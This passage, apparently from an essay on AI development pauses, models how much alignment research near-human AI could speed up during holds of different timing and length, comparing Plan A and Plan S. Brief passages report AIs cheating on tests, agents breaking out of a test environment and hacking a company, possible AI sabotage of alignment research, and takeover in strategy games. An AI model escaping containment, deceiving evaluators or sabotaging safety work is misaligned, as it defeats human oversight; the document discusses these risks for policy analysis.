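Finnveden also cautioned that the hold might not happen at all. A rival who stole the model would end the lead at once. A company might be unable to pay for development without releasing its systems, and competitors would learn something from each release about how it had built them. The hold might also require developers to give up a great deal while under intense pressure. He thought the amount of work AI could safely do would depend on how much alignment research people had done beforehand, so the headcount partly depends on that research too.

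The 2023 calculation missed one way the extra tokens could be more valuable. A later reader of Finnveden's companion post pointed out that a model can use extra tokens to think for longer and give better answers, as well as to give more of them. During a hold, however, longer thinking would also make the AI more capable than it was when the hold began, and a rule that covered only training would not prevent that.

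### What the freed compute adds

Finnveden was right that a hold would free a lot of computing power. The earlier table's progress speedups for near-human AI are for a constant amount of compute, so they don't include the effect of the extra computing power.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If a hold moved all the capability research compute to safety, safety researchers would have 11 times as much compute. The freed share could be larger, since Gan finds from one leading company's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending was not for serving paying customers.

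The next table applies Greenblatt's formula to an elevenfold increase. It keeps the labour speedups and exponents from before.

| Researcher | Exponent on compute | Progress speedup, same compute | Progress speedup, 11 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment engineer training large models | 0.45 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Researcher with a mixed week | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Theorist | 0.05 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
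| Conceptual researcher | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

For the engineer, the extra compute raises progress more than the help from AI does, and by an even larger factor if labour is a poor substitute for compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, the engineer's labour speedup of 4.9 multiplies progress by only 1.7 if compute stays the same, but by 6.8 with 11 times as much compute.

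A one-year hold would then give the researcher with a mixed week about 3.6 baseline years of sound results instead of 1.8. These figures are probably optimistic. Nobody has tested the formula on such a large jump, and a team that has always had 5% of a company's compute would need time to design experiments that make good use of 55%. Its reviewers would also have many more results to check.

The company may not give the compute to safety research. The AI Futures Project has described one option in which all compute serves customers during a pause. Alignment researchers would then gain time but no extra chips. Some chips may also be hard to reassign. Gan cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but warns that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

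Some compute can stay available for safety work after the hold ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months. After a one-year hold, the company would have four times as much, so it could repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The three eighths this frees could continue to support alignment research while capability rose again.

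### When part of the work stays slow

A single speedup figure doesn't show how the yield changes during a hold. Suppose alignment still needs 10 baseline years of crisp work and 10 of conceptual work. If near-human AI makes crisp work 20 times as fast and conceptual work 1.5 times as fast, the crisp work takes half a year and the conceptual work about 6.7 years. Done in sequence, they take about 7.2 years instead of 20, an overall speedup of 2.8.

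If researchers do the crisp work first, a short hold looks extremely productive.

| Length of hold | Baseline years completed | Average speedup | Years of work left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 10.8 | 10.8 | 6.2 |
| 2 years | 12.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 years | 13.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 7.2 years | 20 | 2.8 | 0 |

After six months, the field has finished half the work, measured in baseline years, but has used only 7% of the time the whole job will take. Had it started with the conceptual work, a one-year hold would have completed 1.5 baseline years of work instead of 10.8, and the remaining work would still take 6.2 years. Because the number of baseline years depends so much on which work comes first, a government judging whether a hold is long enough should ask how much time the remaining work would take.

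Even if AI did the crisp work instantly, the job would take 6.7 years. Doubling the speed of conceptual work, from 1.5 to 3 times, would cut the total to 3.8 years. Making half of the conceptual work crisp, by finding ways to test it experimentally, would cut the total to about 4.1 years.

Separate teams could do the two kinds of work at the same time, but that would save at most half a year. It might save less, because conceptual researchers often need experimental results before they know which questions to ask.

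### Diminishing returns

Later research may also be worth less than earlier research. AI held at one level can solve only the problems within its reach, and it will probably solve the easiest first. A small example is the agent that found about a week's worth of improvements to an algorithm, then little more on a second run. In a long hold, people would increasingly have to supply new questions or better tools to keep the AI productive.

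One way to allow for this is to assume that each doubling of the total alignment research ever done is equally valuable. If the field has done 10 baseline years of work so far, a hold that adds 2 provides about 0.26 of a doubling, and one that adds 10 provides a full doubling. The second hold produces five times as much research but has only 3.8 times the value. The assumption is arbitrary, but some correction of this kind is needed whenever the easy problems come first.

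Gan's model of risk has a different source of diminishing returns. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model, and each equal amount of research cuts that danger by the same proportion. If a company devotes all its compute to safety, the danger halves about every 2.9 months. The first halving removes half of the original danger, but the fourth removes only a sixteenth, even though the research has not slowed down.

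At that rate, a year would reduce the danger to about a seventeenth of what it was. If safety research were half as productive, a year would reduce it only to about a quarter. Gan fitted the rate to the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk and says that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Still, the gap between the two results is a good indication of how much the case for a hold depends on how productive the research is.

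Returns could instead increase for a while, because some findings are of little use until others complete them. For example, a proof may depend on a definition that nobody has found yet. A hold that ended just before the missing piece was found would have achieved much less than its baseline years suggest.

### The time AI would have spent there anyway

Even without a hold, researchers would have near-human AI for some time before stronger systems replaced it, so a hold adds only the research done in the extra time.

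Suppose near-human AI would normally last six months before something much stronger arrived, and during that stage the field would complete 1.8 baseline years of sound research per calendar year. Researchers would complete 0.9 baseline years without a hold and 2.7 with a one-year hold, three times as much. If the stage would last two years without a hold, the same one-year hold would raise the total from 3.6 to 5.4, a 50% increase. The hold adds 1.8 baseline years in both cases, but with diminishing returns those years are worth more when the stage would otherwise be short.

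The stage may be very short. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They moved these dates earlier mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Changing one assumption can make the stage much longer. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model to separate two kinds of judgement in capability research. The first is whether a small-scale improvement will also work at large scale, which AI can learn from repeated trials. The second is whether an improvement in the measured score makes the system better in practice, which is much harder to supervise. If AI gets better at both equally fast, the model predicts AI that outperforms top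 experts in June 2027. If AI gets better at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Slow progress on judgement that is hard to supervise can therefore delay capability research too, in this case giving alignment researchers 20 more months without any hold.

Rivals limit how long a hold can last. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. The field could therefore gain roughly 1.8 baseline years of research from one country holding alone, or 3.6 if that country's companies gave the freed compute to alignment research.

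Whether that is enough depends on how much work is left. In an earlier essay quoted by Gould and Bostock, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an international agreement such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. At 1.8 to 3.6 baseline years per year of hold, a hold of one or two years would yield about 2 to 7 baseline years. That could be plenty if the remaining problems are mostly crisp, but in the two-part case a two-year hold would still leave more than five years of conceptual work.

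## Whether to hold earlier or later

A year-long hold yields more research when the AI doing the work is more capable, which is a reason to let AI improve before the hold begins. But a later hold may be shorter or never happen, and more capable AI may be harder to trust. People who want to slow AI down disagree about which of these considerations matters more.

### Plan A's hold at the level of top experts

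The most detailed proposal for a late hold is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario usually called Plan A. Its authors, who include Greenblatt, Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo explains the timetable in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up ways to check on each other. AI then improves at a cautious pace until the mid-2030s, when they stop again at AI that outperforms top human experts. They hold it there until they solve alignment, in about 2040. This level is at or above the top of the near-human range, so estimates of the speedup from near-human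 AI may be too low for it.

The alignment work has four stages. Developers first build strong controls, in which AIs from different companies monitor each other while other AIs try to get past the monitors. Then they improve the training data and study what happens inside the models, until they have AIs that are honest and cooperative in every situation they can test. Kokotajlo is optimistic that this would take a couple of years with huge investment. In the third stage, vast numbers of these AIs do alignment research. In the fourth, they develop systems whose good behaviour people can prove, or at least understand much better. If they fail, the agreement allows the hold to continue.

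In the first two stages, people mostly do ordinary research, with help from AI they can't yet fully trust. Plan A therefore relies on several years of slower progress before the largest speedup begins.

Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as humans, could do it in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, mentions "tens of billions of researcher-years" for the whole effort in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

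These are headcounts like Finnveden's, and they overstate progress for the same reasons. But Kokotajlo's conclusion doesn't need such large numbers. If the AIs took three years to solve alignment, the progress speedup would be only 5 if people would have taken 15 years, and about 17 if they would have taken 50. Kokotajlo expects society to change at a much slower pace than the AIs' thinking, because people still think at their normal speed. The same limit would apply to alignment research that people have to understand before they can approve the next system.

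He also thinks countries will not solve alignment in time, although they probably could if they carried out Plan A really well. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect the plan to fail before the third stage, because decision-makers would approve AIs that only seemed aligned. The AIs speeding up the research might then be sabotaging it.

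### Why a later year could be worth more

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, drafted a separate roadmap for a less favourable case, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they argue that slowing down later lets the company get more help from AI on safety work and study more powerful systems. They would normally have the company stop once AI was capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, provided it could also be made trustworthy.

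The argument for holding later is strongest when the length of the hold is fixed. A company with a six-month lead can hold for about six months whenever it stops, so stopping later clearly yields more research if the lead lasts and the company can still control its AI.

An older argument for holding later comes from the 2023 debates about a pause. Supporters of a conditional pause wanted developers to stop when tests showed that a model was becoming dangerous, for instance because it could copy itself and operate without human help. They argued that safety researchers needed access to powerful models, and that clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to stop for longer. A speedup figure does not capture the need for access, because some experiments are impossible with a weaker model, however fast researchers work. For example, researchers could not study how models behave when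 they recognise a test until models could recognise tests.

This is now a weaker reason to wait, because current models already recognise tests and cheat on tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Researchers who held AI at today's level would have plenty of misbehaviour to study, although they could still miss problems that appear only in stronger models.

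Greenblatt and Larsen might favor stopping earlier if control methods were going to fail before AI reached the planned level. But they think accepting some risk of losing control on the way would probably be safer overall, because the company would have more time to make sure it could safely hand the work over to AI. They would also consider stopping earlier if the company had a large lead, or if its rivals advanced mainly by stealing its models and methods, since slowing down would then slow the rivals too and put the company at little disadvantage.

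They would go further before holding if the AI's ability, rather than human understanding, limited the research. But they expect human understanding to be the limit, because people would have to hold back a smarter AI until they could follow its work. The case for holding later therefore weakens once better AI no longer produces sound results faster. If that is already true of conceptual research, holding later will not help that part of the field much.

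A hold also has to let researchers use the AI. The AI Futures Project has run about ten strategy games in which players began with an agreement like Plan A. 80,000 Hours reports that in roughly two of them, the players cut compute sharply because they could not see how others were using it. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs could not automate alignment research, so the field made little progress in several years. A new government then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The games reflect what the players and organisers expected to happen, so they are weak evidence about the real world.

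### The case for stopping as soon as possible

Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) questions whether an early pause would use up the time available for a later one. Grace thinks a first pause would make another more likely, because people would have built the institutions for it and seen that it was possible. Suppose the speedup in alignment research is 1.5 during a six-month hold now and 4 during a one-year hold later. If the first hold does not shorten the second, the two together yield 4.75 baseline years of research, compared with 4 from the later hold alone.

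Some readers were less sure. One thought it about equally likely that an early pause would make a later one harder, since critics could point out that the first had done little to reduce immediate risk. Another expected that nobody would do valuable safety research during an early pause. The visible results of an early hold, or the lack of them, could therefore affect how much time researchers get later.

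Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up capability research, probably by more. The money at stake would also make it harder to stop at that point.

This makes a late start more dangerous. If governments need three months to agree on a hold, and AI progress is five times as fast by then, capabilities will advance as much in that time as they once would have in 15 months. According to the roadmap, AI may also speed up capability research enormously before it is good enough to take over the safety work, if safety depends on conceptual research that AI is comparatively bad at. Waiting for the level that looks best for alignment research might then be too dangerous.

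*Stop AI Now*, from the newsletter *The Real AI*, objects that waiting works only if developers know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and make sure that nobody removes the means of stopping in the meantime. It argues that all three conditions are doubtful, and warns that a few months or years might not be enough to identify the problems.

### A much longer halt

Some people think the decisive work will hardly speed up at all. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader distinguished the experimental research at AI companies from the theoretical work of MIRI and researchers such as John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes. The reader thought compute was basically useless for the theoretical work and would probably remain so for a few more decades. If so, Plan A's growing supply of chips would help the research this reader considers dangerous but not the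 research they think matters.

One of Plan A's authors called this reasonable, and said that Plan S ("shut it all down"), one of the alternatives the scenario describes, might even be better than Plan A. A person who worked on the scenario for months prefers a version that would buy more than 25 years. This person thinks another option, heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, could buy 15 to 30 years.

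With no help from AI, Plan S's 25-year halt would yield 25 baseline years of research. Plan A's five-year hold would need a speedup of 5 to match that in conceptual work. The earlier estimate for a conceptual researcher with near-human AI was a speedup of 2.0, which would yield 10 baseline years, or 1.2 after a heavy discount for undetected errors, which would yield 6. On these figures, Plan S would produce more conceptual research if it lasts.

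A long halt would also allow the field to grow. If the number of alignment researchers rose by 10% a year, there would be about 11 times as many after 25 years. In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many AI copies makes research 7.7 times as fast. If adding people had the same diminishing returns, the halt would yield about 56 baseline years instead of 25. Another participant in the discussion wanted to use the time to enhance human intelligence, but one of the authors replied that raising it across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years.

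Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that the agreement might break down, for example when a new president takes office. A halt that ended after four years would have produced only about four baseline years of research. Alexander also worries about hidden projects. He reports an estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could reach a dangerous level of AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms might later make it possible to train such AI on ordinary academic computers. He therefore thinks an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

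Plan A could break down too, and the compute built up under it would then make a runaway improvement in AI faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes the runaway improvement about five times as fast, an advance that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). Researchers could do almost nothing in that time, so they would have to rely on what they had finished during the hold.

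Plan A answers that countries would destroy the chips built under the agreement if it collapsed. Kokotajlo also sees an advantage in having more compute, because developers could use a safer design even if it was ten times less efficient.

### The break-even point

The next table shows how long a hold would have to last to produce 20 baseline years of research. The speedups are for sound results, after the discount for errors that reviewers miss.

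| Speedup | Hold needed for 20 baseline years | Hold that matches five years at a speedup of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 9 months |
| 30 | 0.7 years | 3 months |

A later hold yields more research than an earlier one if

later speedup ÷ earlier speedup > earlier length ÷ later length

A later hold that is half as long is therefore still worth more if the speedup is more than double.

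The earlier estimates for near-human AI do not reach that threshold. For the researcher with a mixed week, today's AI gives a labour speedup of about 1.8. With the same labour exponent of 0.7, that becomes a progress speedup of 1.5. Near-human AI gives 2.2, which is only about 1.5 times as much. For the engineer, the theorist and the conceptual researcher, the ratio is between 1.4 and 1.6. A hold at the near-human level would therefore have to last about two thirds as long as a hold today to produce as much research. Moving capability compute to safety research would not change these ratios in Greenblatt's formula, because it would raise both speedups by the same factor.

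The argument for waiting is much stronger if AI can take over the research completely. Davidson and Houlden's median speedup for fully automated capability research was 8, more than five times the present speedup of 1.5. If alignment research gained as much, a one-year hold at that level would be worth more than a five-year hold now. But alignment research could gain less, because it includes safety checks that their estimate leaves out.

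The later hold might never happen, which raises the speedup it would need to justify waiting. Suppose each of the three conditions in *Stop AI Now* has an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance that all three are met is then only 51%. For a later hold half as long to yield more research on average, its speedup would have to be about four times today's, instead of twice. If today's speedup is 1.5, the later one would have to be about 6. Even this estimate is too favourable to waiting, because it counts a failure to stop only as lost research time, when it could be catastrophic.

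### Which estimates would change the answer

Measurements on successive models could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could test each new model on the same set of conceptual problems and measure how much faster experts reach sound conclusions with its help. If the speedup stayed near 1.2, supporters of a late hold would have little reason to wait for the sake of conceptual work. If it rose to 5 or more, a five-year hold would produce at least as much conceptual progress as a 25-year halt, and supporters of Plan S would lose their main argument about research.

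How long agreements last matters just as much. Kokotajlo says he would favour something closer to Plan S if he became convinced that countries could make stable deals lasting decades. If even a ten-year slowdown seemed to depend on blind trust, he would want something faster than Plan A.

The loudest objection to Plan A, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence is not coming soon. If so, researchers will have many years with AI at each level anyway, and a hold at any level will add proportionally less time.

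The choice also depends on whether developers can make AI more useful for alignment without making it more capable in general. If they can, the speedup could grow during an early hold. Braun thought better tools alone could make one research agenda 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Suppose such improvements steadily raised the speedup from 1.5 to 3 over a four-year hold. The hold would then yield 9 baseline years instead of 6, and a later two-year hold would need a speedup of 4.5, rather than 3, to match it.

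The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that many changes that make AI better at safety work might also increase its other abilities. Under Plan A, companies could still research new algorithms if they published them, and the participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. A stricter hold would have to ban some tools that speed up alignment research, which would keep the speedup near its starting level and strengthen the case for starting the hold later. A looser hold would let capabilities rise gradually, so it would be safer to start it well below the level at which people could lose control.
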